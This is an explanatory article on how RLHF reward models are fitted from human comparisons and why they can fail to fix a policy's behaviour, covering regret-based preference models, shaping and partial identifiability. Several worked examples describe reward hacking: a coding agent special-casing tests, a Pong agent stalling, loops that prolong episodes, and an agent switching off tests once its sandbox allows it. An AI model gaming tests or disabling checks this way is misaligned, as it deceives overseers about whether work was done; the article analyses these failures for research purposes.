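# How reward models trained on human judgements shape, and fail to settle, what a policy does

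## Reward models, preference models and policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful answers. To train a chatbot this way, a developer shows people two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. RLHF converts many such comparisons into a numerical score for any answer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now call it a central framework for fitting large language models to human preferences.

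Training involves two learned models, a policy and a reward model. The policy is the system being trained, and it gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The reward model scores the policy's actions. A related term is preference model, which means a model that predicts which of two items a person would prefer. It usually gives each item a hidden score and compares the two, so developers can use its scoring function as a reward model.

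### From comparisons to a score

Most later accounts start from the method used for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by further training its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example replies to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking. Finally, the policy wrote new replies to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. This step used no human labels, so the reward model's errors about people's preferences went uncorrected into the policy's training.

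To build the reward model, the researchers removed the final layer of a language model and trained the rest to put out a single number for a prompt and a complete reply. Fitting that number to comparisons requires a choice rule, an assumed formula that turns hidden scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to another. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

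Here r_i and r_j are the scores of the two items. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. The rule is an assumption about how people choose, and there are alternatives. One assumes that people compare the regret in each item, which is the expected reward lost by taking its actions instead of the best ones available.

Fitting then means adjusting the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, with r_w the score of the preferred reply and r_l the score of the other, the loss is

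loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

and training lowers its average over all pairs. A reward model that puts the preferred reply one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair. One that puts it a point behind incurs 1.31. As Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only differences enter the formula: add 100 to every score and each predicted probability stays as it was. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted theirs until the contractors' own example replies averaged zero.

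The human judgements that a reward model learns to predict are somewhat noisy. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed on 77.3%. The researchers considered these rates quite high for so complex a task, which seems fair, but a reward model fitted to such data summarises many conflicting judgements.

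### From a score to a policy

Training the policy on the score alone would be risky, because a reward model is only dependable on replies somewhat like those people compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the usual notation x is a prompt, y a reply, π the policy under training and π_ref the policy it started from, and the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

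average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the replies that π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is the average, over π's replies, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. A reply that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start incurs a penalty of 2.3β, so its score must be at least that much higher to offset it.

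*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), a paper on training models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason concerns overoptimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score while the quality people see declines.

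This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues set out. The best policy gives each reply the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose one reply scores higher than another by exactly β. Training to the optimum then multiplies its odds against the other by e, or about 2.7. A reply that the starting policy would never write stays at zero, whatever its score. Two developers could thus share one reward model and still end up with different policies, because they started from different places or set β differently.

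Nobody computes this solution directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible reply. The InstructGPT researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples replies, scores them and shifts the policy's probabilities in small, limited steps. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula to express the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits those directly to the comparisons. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still assumes the Bradley–Terry rule.

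### The origin of the method, and a stuck game of Pong

The modern form of this method dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose experiments were small enough to show how the parts work together. The researchers trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. While the policy acted, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the researchers' program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula.

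Unlike a chatbot's reward model, theirs scored each step and added up those scores to get the score for a clip. People still judged only whole clips, so the model had to infer how much credit each step deserved.

In the paper's best-remembered side experiment, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training and then stopped updating the reward model. On Pong, the table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to long, repetitive rallies. A program made the comparisons from the game's true score, so human error cannot explain the result. As the policy changed, Christiano and colleagues argue, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and there the reward model captured only part of what mattered.

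They concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns. Later work allows for this, though not always fully. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes refining the reward model again with the updated language model and new human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues say that their second and third steps can be repeated indefinitely, but add that most of their comparisons came from policies trained on examples, and only some from policies already trained against a reward model. The Pong agent is a small system in a simple game, and the researchers claim only that the problem occurred "sometimes". It still shows that a reward model can fit its comparisons and yet misdirect a policy whose behaviour no longer resembles the behaviour that was compared.

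### Finished results and unfinished choices

Saying exactly what a score does to behaviour takes a few more terms, which OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* sets out in their standard form. An action is one choice by the policy. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, written τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …), where s stands for a situation and a for an action. The return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it. The value of a situation, V(s), is the return to expect from there on if the policy carries on as it is. Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the policy first takes action a and then carries on as it is. The difference between them is the advantage:

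A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average choice in that situation. This subject also involves the outcome, which is what can be judged when the attempt is over.

A chatbot's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and the outcome is the whole reply. An agent with tools instead issues commands, such as opening a file or running a program, and receives results it did not choose. *Training Pipeline*, course notes from Calvin University, therefore includes the tool calls and their results in the trajectory.

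| | Chatbot reply | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | the prompt and the tokens so far | the task, earlier commands and their results |
| Action | the next token | the next command or edit |
| Outcome | the whole reply | the final state of the program |
| Usual scorer | a reward model | a set of tests |

Terminology for the policy's actions varies. Lambert treats the entire reply as one action, since the score covers all of it and nothing from outside intervenes. That describes the scoring fairly but leaves out that the policy produces the reply piece by piece. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a step, though they state explicitly that their reward model scored only entire summaries.

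A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each action before the result exists. The reward model computes r(x, y) and needs all of y to do it. At step t, the policy has only the situation s_t and must give a probability to each possible next action. The link between them is Q, the expected reward over everything that may still follow, including the policy's own later choices and whatever the tools return. The same first move can therefore have a high value for one policy and a low value for another under the same reward model. For example, starting a proof by contradiction has a high value only for a policy that can finish the proof.

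PPO handles this with another learned model, the value function, which estimates at each token the return still to come. It is easy to confuse with the reward model because both take in text and output a number, and Ouyang and colleagues even initialised their value function from their reward model. In Lambert's account of the difference, a reward model learns from comparisons of complete replies, and its score for a given reply does not depend on who wrote it. A value function learns from the current policy's attempts, so its target changes whenever the policy does.

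### Learned scorers and programmed checks

When a program can check the answer to a task, developers can use the result as the score instead of relying on a model of human judgement. For example, a program can check whether a sum is right or whether a piece of software passes its unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one). Lambert calls training of this kind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Calvin notes say it is attractive because human ranking is slow, costly and inconsistent between raters, and because it is hard to tell which step of a long trajectory went wrong.

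Current practice uses both checkable problems and reward models. Lambert's account of the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, includes a long stage of training on checkable reasoning problems and a later stage that combines such checks with reward models for general preferences. Several 2026 recipes go further and train separate specialist models for different kinds of task before merging them into one.

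The two kinds of scorer fail in different ways. A learned scorer picks up biases that nobody intended. The one trained by Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries. When shown summaries that people had edited to be better and shorter, it preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A unit test has no such bias and is consistent, but it checks only the cases its author thought of. Neither scorer gives the policy feedback until there is a result to examine. Both can also depend on a partial view of that result. For example, a simulated robot hand may appear on camera to have grasped an object when it has not.

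In an invented example, an agent must fix a failing program. It can make an honest attempt to find and fix the fault, which passes the tests 60% of the time. Or it can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which always passes but repairs nothing. The score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The true value is 1 only for a real repair. For simplicity, every honest attempt that passes counts as a real repair.

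Suppose the policy currently special-cases half the time and attempts an honest repair the other half. Its expected score is then 0.8, so special-casing has an advantage of +0.2 and honest repair has an advantage of −0.2. Its expected true value is 0.3, which gives special-casing an advantage of −0.3 and honest repair an advantage of +0.3. Using the score therefore reverses the sign of both advantages, even though the score is correct for every honest attempt, pass or fail.

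The scorer gives a special-cased program and a successful repair the same mark once the tests have run. The options differ only beforehand, when the policy has to choose between special-casing, which is certain to score 1, and attempting a repair, which scores 1 three times in five.

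## Whether people judge results or decisions

Suppose someone compares two attempts to fix a failing program. One agent wrote special cases to pass the tests, and the other tried an honest repair that failed. Neither program works, so someone who judges results has no reason to prefer either attempt, but someone who judges decisions prefers the honest repair because it had a 60% chance of working.

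The data used to train a reward model records which attempt a person picked but not why, so developers have to assume a reason, which they build into the choice rule. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two choice rules for segments, which are stretches of a trajectory like the short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people.

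### Partial return and regret

Most work on RLHF assumes that people tend to prefer the segment that collected more reward. If R_1 and R_2 are the partial returns of two segments, meaning the sums of the rewards along them, then

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R_1 − R_2)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with partial returns as the hidden scores. The alternative that Knox and colleagues propose is that people tend to prefer the segment whose choices were closer to optimal:

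P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(regret_2 − regret_1)

The order is reversed because less regret is better.

Regret compares what happened with the best that could have happened. Write V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) for the values V and Q introduced earlier when the policy chooses optimally from then on instead of carrying on as it is. The optimal advantage is the difference between them:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

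It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

In a task without chance, a step that earns r_t and leads to situation s_(t+1) loses V\*(s_t) − [r_t + V\*(s_(t+1))] compared with acting optimally. When these losses are added up over a segment of T steps, the values of the situations in between cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(s_0) − [R + V\*(s_T)]

Chance complicates this, because a good choice can turn out badly. The luck in a step is how much better it went than the action deserved, [r_t + V\*(s_(t+1))] − Q\*(s_t, a_t). Adding this to the loss cancels everything that happened after the choice and leaves V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t), which is −A\*(s_t, a_t). The regret of a whole segment is therefore the negated sum of its optimal advantages:

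regret = −[A\*(s_0, a_0) + … + A\*(s_(T−1), a_(T−1))]

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a grid in which each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each have a partial return of −2, but one heads towards the goal and the other heads away. If both start five steps from the goal, V\* at the start is −5. The first segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return rule gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret rule gives the first a 98% chance.

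The 2022 paper also compares two clips of driving. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it leaves out the crash, but few people would probably prefer it.

### A reckless choice that turns out well

In both examples, a person who cared only about results could still agree with the regret rule by thinking about what will happen next. Cases involving luck distinguish judging results from judging decisions more clearly.

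Suppose a delivery van can take an icy shortcut or the main road, and the task ends after one trip. The shortcut gives +2 one time in ten and −2 otherwise, for an average of −1.6. The main road gives +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Someone then compares a trip on which the shortcut happened to work with one on which the main road happened to be blocked.

The partial returns are 2 and −1, so the partial-return rule gives a 95% chance that the person prefers the reckless trip. The regret of taking the shortcut is 0.8 − (−1.6) = 2.4 and the regret of taking the main road is 0, regardless of how the trips turned out. The regret rule therefore gives only an 8% chance that the person prefers the reckless trip.

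*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate rule called change in expected return. It scores a segment by R + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s_0), the reward collected plus the improvement in prospects. If outcomes don't depend on chance, this score is exactly the negative of regret. Otherwise it gives credit for good luck, so it agrees with the partial-return rule on the two van trips.

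### How people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game to find out which rule people follow. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to drive a van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move usually cost 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Players learned these values as sums of money, drove the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers discarded the data of people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

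The regret rule predicted these choices better. Its average loss on held-out data was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made, so neither rule predicted individual choices well. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

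The choice of rule also affected the trained policies. With groups of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions fitted under the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the partial-return rule. With about 180 or more, reward functions fitted under either rule always did. The partial-return rule's success depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, its policy did worse than one that moved at random.

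This is decent evidence that people look beyond the reward collected within a clip. It is weaker evidence that they judge decisions, because nothing in the game happened by chance. Regret and change in expected return are the same in such a game, so the results would also fit people who care only about outcomes but think ahead. The players had also just learned the exact value of everything on the grid, unlike people who compare chatbot replies.

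Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added chance to the game with tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Each group of ten people answered one of three questions about pairs of paths. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" did not move people significantly closer to the regret rule than asking which they preferred. Asking which they would rather start with did, although the researchers had meant that wording to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. With groups this small, the experiment is weak evidence about how people treat luck.

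Their other experiments, in the version without chance, show that the way researchers collect comparisons can change what the comparisons reflect. Showing people each segment's partial return or its regret moved their choices towards the displayed quantity. Teaching ten people to calculate either quantity had a similar effect. Those who learned to use partial return continued to do so in a different game, but those who learned to use regret did not follow it more closely there. The researchers suspect fatigue, and note that untrained people's choices already fitted the regret rule fairly well. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's choices slightly towards partial return.

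### Which comparisons reveal the best policies

The rule people follow also affects how much a developer can learn from them. Knox and colleagues imagine people who follow one rule exactly and compare every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. A rule identifies the optimal policies if every reward function that best fits those comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

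When people compare segments by regret, their comparisons provably determine which policies are optimal. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its choices are optimal, and no segment can have less. The highest-ranked segments are therefore the optimal ones, and together they contain every optimal action in every situation. A reward function that reproduces the comparisons under the regret rule must rank the same segments highest, so it has the same optimal policies as the reward function behind people's judgements.

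The partial-return rule can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action always gives 0, while a risky action gives either a win or −10 with equal probability. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is better on average, and if it is worth 9, the safe action is. A person who always picks the higher partial return will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so the comparisons can't be used to tell which action is better on average. Mistakes help because people make more of them when two segments are close in value, so the error rate can be used to infer how large the gaps are.

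Even when people make mistakes, their comparisons can fail to determine the best policy in tasks that can end at different times. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length. But in the grid where each step has a reward of −1, it raises that reward to +1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Comparisons of single steps under the partial-return rule also give no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count than immediate ones, although changing it can change which policy is best.

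These proofs support asking people to judge decisions, if they can do it. They do not show that people already do.

### A reward that is really an advantage

Developers usually fit the partial-return rule whatever their raters are doing. In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues work out what they get if the raters are in fact judging by regret. Both rules have the same form, with some function g added up over the steps of each segment:

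P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(sum of g over segment 1 − sum of g over segment 2)

If people choose by partial return, the fitted g approximates the reward. If they choose by regret, the same program run on the same kind of data fits a g that approximates A\*, because regret is the negated sum of A\*. The developer then treats g as a reward and trains a policy to maximize its total.

This looks like a serious mistake. A\* already takes the future into account, so adding it up over a trajectory seems to count the future twice. But if g equals A\* exactly, the mistake is harmless. In every situation the best action has an A\* of 0 and every other action has less, so the highest total a policy can collect from any point is 0. Under this new reward, the return from taking action a and then acting optimally is

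A\*(s, a) + 0 = A\*(s, a)

The best action is therefore unchanged. The discount factor also stops mattering, because it multiplies a future value of 0. This is a case of potential-based shaping, which changes rewards without changing the optimal policies.

Using A\* as a reward can speed up learning, since each action's immediate reward already shows whether it was a good choice. In 100 simulated tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned approximation of A\* than with the true reward. But someone who knew g was an advantage could skip this training and take the action with the highest g each time.

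### How errors and loops break this

The argument depends on the best action scoring exactly 0 in every state, but nothing ensures that a fitted function meets this condition. As with the partial-return rule, adding a constant to g changes no comparison between segments of equal length, so the data do not determine g's overall level.

In the grid where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an A\* of 0, and a step away has an A\* of −2 because it uses one step and adds another to the route. Suppose the fitted function is 1.5 too high everywhere, which makes these scores 1.5 and −0.5. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring action still goes straight to the goal. A policy trained to maximise the total score can do better by stepping forwards and back indefinitely, because each round trip adds 1 and reaching the goal would end the gains.

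Knox and colleagues use "loop" to mean a segment that starts and ends in the same situation. If any loop has a positive total reward and later rewards count in full, the policy does best by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total reward, the policy will try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going.

They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, using simulated preferences that followed the regret rule. Treating g as a reward and taking the highest-scoring action gave different results in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better method was the one predicted from the best loop's total and whether an optimal policy would finish the task. So the error often did no damage, at least in small grids with simulated raters. This may partly explain why fitting the partial-return rule has worked so well in practice.

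The researchers partly remedied this by extending some segments past the end of the task with steps in which the agent stays put and earns nothing. This gives the comparisons a fixed zero and brought the best score in each situation closer to it, though not all the way. They advise against the more direct fix of subtracting the highest score in every situation, because developers seldom know how people judged. The subtraction is correct if people judged by regret, but it can change the optimal policies if they judged by partial return.

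### Judges with mistaken beliefs

The regret rule also assumes that people can recognise an optimal choice. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider this the rule's main weakness, since one reason to build AI systems is to make decisions that people cannot make well.

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will re-enter on the right, so the person prefers a path that heads left. If a learning system knows that the grid does not wrap around and assumes the person knows this too, it mistakes the false belief for a goal and concludes that there must be something valuable at the left edge.

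Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, R + V(s_T). It resembles change in expected return, but V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. Fitting r and V as separate functions lets V capture the mistaken beliefs while r describes the goal. They simulated two judges on a 5-by-5 grid who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. Training recovered the same reward function from both, but reasonable accuracy required about 15,000 comparisons, a large number for such a small grid.

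They also worked out what happens when a developer fits a different rule from the one people follow. The table assumes unlimited data and a learning system that has an accurate model of how the task works. "No" means training can produce a reward function that misrepresents what the person wants.

| How people choose | Fit partial return | Fit regret | Fit bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
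| Regret, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

On this analysis, fitting the bootstrapped return is the safest choice, but it still fails when the people making the comparisons both judge by regret and misunderstand the task. It also describes someone who gives credit for luck, so it would misdescribe a person who preferred the careful van driver. The evidence that people think ahead supports the regret rule and the bootstrapped return about equally, and Marklund and Van Roy did not test human judges.

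### Single replies and conversations

In one common use of RLHF, the regret rule and the partial-return rule predict the same preferences. This happens when nothing is left to chance and both segments start in the same state and finish the task. The final values are then 0, so each segment's regret is V\*(s_0) − R, where R is its partial return. V\*(s_0) is the same for both segments and cancels when they are compared, so the regret rule becomes the partial-return rule.

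Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if the developer treats the interaction as ending with the reply. The advantage of a reply is then its reward minus the reward of the best possible reply to that prompt. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every reply to a prompt does not change how the replies compare. It does not change the trained policy either, because the amount cancels in the formula for the optimal policy. In this case, the score can be called either a reward or an advantage.

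In a conversation, a reply affects what the user writes next. Suppose a user asks for help with a vague legal problem. One reply offers a generic answer, and another asks which country the user lives in. The question contains little help, so its immediate reward is low, but it may well be the best move, and a rater who judges decisions would prefer it.

Knox and colleagues argue that interpreting the score as an optimal advantage, rather than a reward, gives a more coherent account of how developers trained systems such as ChatGPT. The developers score each reply on its own and train the policy as though nothing follows, even though the conversation continues. If the score is a reward for that reply alone, ignoring the rest of the conversation needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues find none. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for later turns, so choosing the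 highest-scoring reply is correct. The training program is the same under both interpretations. The advantage interpretation applies to whole replies and does not show which tokens in a reply were good choices.

It is also hard for the rater, who has to foresee where the conversation will go. A rater who wrongly expects questions to annoy users will mark down good questions, the problem Marklund and Van Roy describe. Adding up scores over many turns brings back the problem with loops, because a policy can raise its total by prolonging the conversation if scores are somewhat too high overall, or by cutting it short if they are too low.

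More recently, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied regret directly to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue. Their method, RePO, modifies DPO and changes the definition of regret. Knox and colleagues assume optimal choices after each step, whereas RePO compares optimal behaviour with how the model that wrote the text would continue. In practice, RePO scores a token partly by how well the rest of the text fits the policy under training.

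RePO outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges the replies. After a correction for length, a small model won 36.6% of comparisons when trained with RePO and 23.9% when trained with DPO. For a larger model, the figures were 55.1% and 32.9%. In a separate test on mathematics, the researchers cut the endings off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Training on 30,000 such pairs raised the small DPO model's accuracy on school-level problems from 72.6% to 77.7%, but barely changed that of the RePO model, which was already at 80.5%. The researchers conclude that RePO has a built-in tendency to favour finished solutions, which DPO has to learn from examples.

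None of this directly tests how people judge. Kim and colleagues used synthetic data for general preferences and labelled their mathematical data by whether the answers were correct. A rival method called KTO assumes that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and does not use regret. It scored higher than RePO at both model sizes on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a model as judge.

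## What perfect scores leave undecided about actions

Two reward models can predict every comparison perfectly but still differ on which action is best, even with unlimited, correctly recorded comparisons and a known choice rule.

In statistics, a quantity is partially identifiable when even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of possibilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the set of possible reward functions for many kinds of data that developers use to learn rewards. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. If all the reward functions in the set have the same optimal policies, a developer who only wants an optimal policy can use any of them.

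### Changes that no comparison reveals

Skalse and colleagues assume that people compare trajectories by return, and they consider two ideal judges. An error-free judge always picks the trajectory with the higher return. A noisy judge follows the Bradley–Terry rule, and the developer repeats each question until they know exactly how often the judge gives each answer.

A noisy judge is more informative than one who never errs, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two trajectories are in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if the better trajectory wins with probability P, its reward is higher by exactly log(P / (1 − P)).

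If a noisy judge can compare segments of any length, including an empty one in which nothing happens, this formula gives the reward for every step. A step that beats the empty segment 73% of the time has a reward of 1. Such comparisons would also reveal a constant added to every step's reward, which comparisons between segments of equal length cannot do. It is unclear how a real person would interpret a request to compare a step with an empty segment.

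The table gives the results for each kind of comparison. A step is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no attempt at the task can get to it. Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The next part explains shaping, another change to the rewards.

| Judge | Items compared | Changes that no comparison reveals | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
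|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | segments of any length | rewards for impossible steps | yes |
| Noisy | whole trajectories | rewards for unreachable steps, shaping | yes |
| Error-free | segments of any length | rewards for impossible steps, scaling, sometimes more | not always |
| Error-free | whole trajectories | at least rewards for unreachable steps, shaping and scaling | not always |
| Error-free | gambles over whole trajectories | rewards for unreachable steps, shaping, scaling | yes |

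How precisely an error-free judge's comparisons of segments determine the rewards depends on the environment. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 1.9, and each later reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Taking the lesser action twice is then worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the better action once, so the judge is indifferent between the two. This tie fixes the ratio of the rewards and leaves only their scale undetermined. In an environment where only one step has a nonzero reward, there are no such ties, and any positive reward for that step gives the same ranking.

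Multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which policy earns the highest return, but it matters when training includes a KL penalty. Doubling every score then has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the weight on the penalty. A developer who knew only the ranking would therefore have to choose the scale some other way.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a way to alter rewards without altering the best actions. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential, and gives 0 to situations in which the task is over. Then replace the reward for each step with

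R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the situation the step leads to and γ is the discount factor.

For example, an agent that handles bug reports can be in three states: it has a report, it has diagnosed the fault, or it is done. When it has a report, it can patch the program at once or diagnose the fault. After a diagnosis, it can repair the fault or start over. The table shows its rewards before and after shaping, with γ = 1.

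| Step | Original reward | Shaped, with Φ = 4 after diagnosis and 0 elsewhere | Shaped, with Φ = V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once (report → done) | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Diagnose (report → diagnosed) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Repair (diagnosed → done) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Start over (diagnosed → report) | −1 | −5 | −1 |

Diagnosing and then repairing scores 2 points higher than patching immediately under all three sets of rewards. A noisy judge of whole trajectories would therefore prefer it 88% of the time whichever set is the true one, so these comparisons cannot identify the true set. Comparisons of single steps could, because the judge would prefer the repair step to the diagnosis step 99% of the time under the original rewards but only 5% of the time with a potential of 4.

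The agent gains a situation's potential Φ(s) on arriving and loses it on leaving, so over a whole trajectory shaping adds only −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every trajectory from that start. Comparisons between those trajectories therefore don't reveal the shaping. If tasks can begin in several situations and the judge compares across them, the shaping stays hidden only when all the starting situations have equal potentials. From any later situation s, shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so each action's advantage is unchanged.

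The last column uses the optimal value V\* as the potential. In a deterministic task, this turns the reward into the optimal advantage, which is why training on an exact advantage, as in Knox and colleagues' work, leaves the best actions unchanged.

Leaving out the subtraction can make the wrong behaviour optimal. If the developer only adds a bonus of 4 for every diagnosis, diagnosing and starting over earns 4 − 1 = 3 per round, so the agent does best to repeat this forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, apart from scaling, potential-based shaping is the only change certain to preserve the optimal policy when nothing more is known about the environment.

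In a known environment, the reward can change in more ways without changing the best policy. In the example, lowering the reward for patching at once from 3 to −100 changes no best action, because patching at once was already the worse option. A noisy judge's choices would reveal that change, so they determine more about the reward than a developer needs to find the best policy.

Shaping can still affect learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that gets the original rewards but starts with Q estimates based on the potential. Two training runs that differ only in shaping could therefore end with different policies if they stop early.

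### When the environment changes

Shaping stays harmless if the environment changes, because its formula uses whichever situation a step leads to. Rewards for impossible steps are more dangerous, because a change in the environment can make those steps possible.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a command that switches off the tests. During training its sandbox blocks this command, so the agent stays where it is and loses a point. In real use the command works and closes the report. Consider two reward functions that are identical except that one gives this closing step −10 and the other gives it +10. They give the same result for every training comparison, whether the judge sees segments or whole trajectories, because the step never occurred in training. In real use, the best course under the first is to diagnose and repair the bug, for a total of 5, while under the second it is to switch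 off the tests, for 10. A developer could end up with either reward function, depending on how the learning algorithm happens to fill in cases it has no data about.

People's judgements of decisions may also fail to show whether the reward depends on how a decision turns out. In the delivery van example, the icy shortcut gives either +2 or −2 and averages −1.6, against 0.8 for the main road. Another reward function might give −1.6 for every trip over the ice, however it turns out, perhaps because the owner dislikes the risk to the van. The regret of taking the shortcut is 2.4 under both reward functions, so a judge who follows the regret rule makes the same choices under both.

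Then someone grits the shortcut, and it works nine times in ten. It now averages 1.6 under the original rewards, which makes it the better route, but it still averages −1.6 under the alternative, so there the van should keep to the main road. Someone judging outcomes would have exposed the difference between the two sets of rewards by preferring a lucky trip over the ice to an unlucky one.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any data that depend on the reward only through Q, as regret does. If a change in the environment alters the probabilities of an action's outcomes, then for any value, some reward function fits all the training data and gives the action that value as its average reward. The proof requires that the reward can depend on the state a step leads to. So comparisons by regret determine the optimal policies for the environment in which people made them,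 but may not determine them after the environment changes.

### Why a ranking is not enough

An error-free judge of outcomes can leave the best action undecided even in an unchanged environment, as the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action showed. Suppose a task can end in a bad, a middling or a good result. People prefer the middling result to the bad one in 73% of comparisons, and the good one to the middling one in 88%. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 1 and 2, so if the bad result scores 0, the middling one scores about 1 and the good one about 3. An agent must choose between an action that always gives the middling result and a gamble that gives the good or the bad result with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average score, about 1.5 compared with 1.

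If people prefer the good result to the middling one in only 62% of comparisons, the gap between those two results is about 0.5 and the scores are 0, 1 and 1.5. The gamble then averages 0.75, which is less than the middling result's score of 1, so the best action changes even though the order of the results stays the same.

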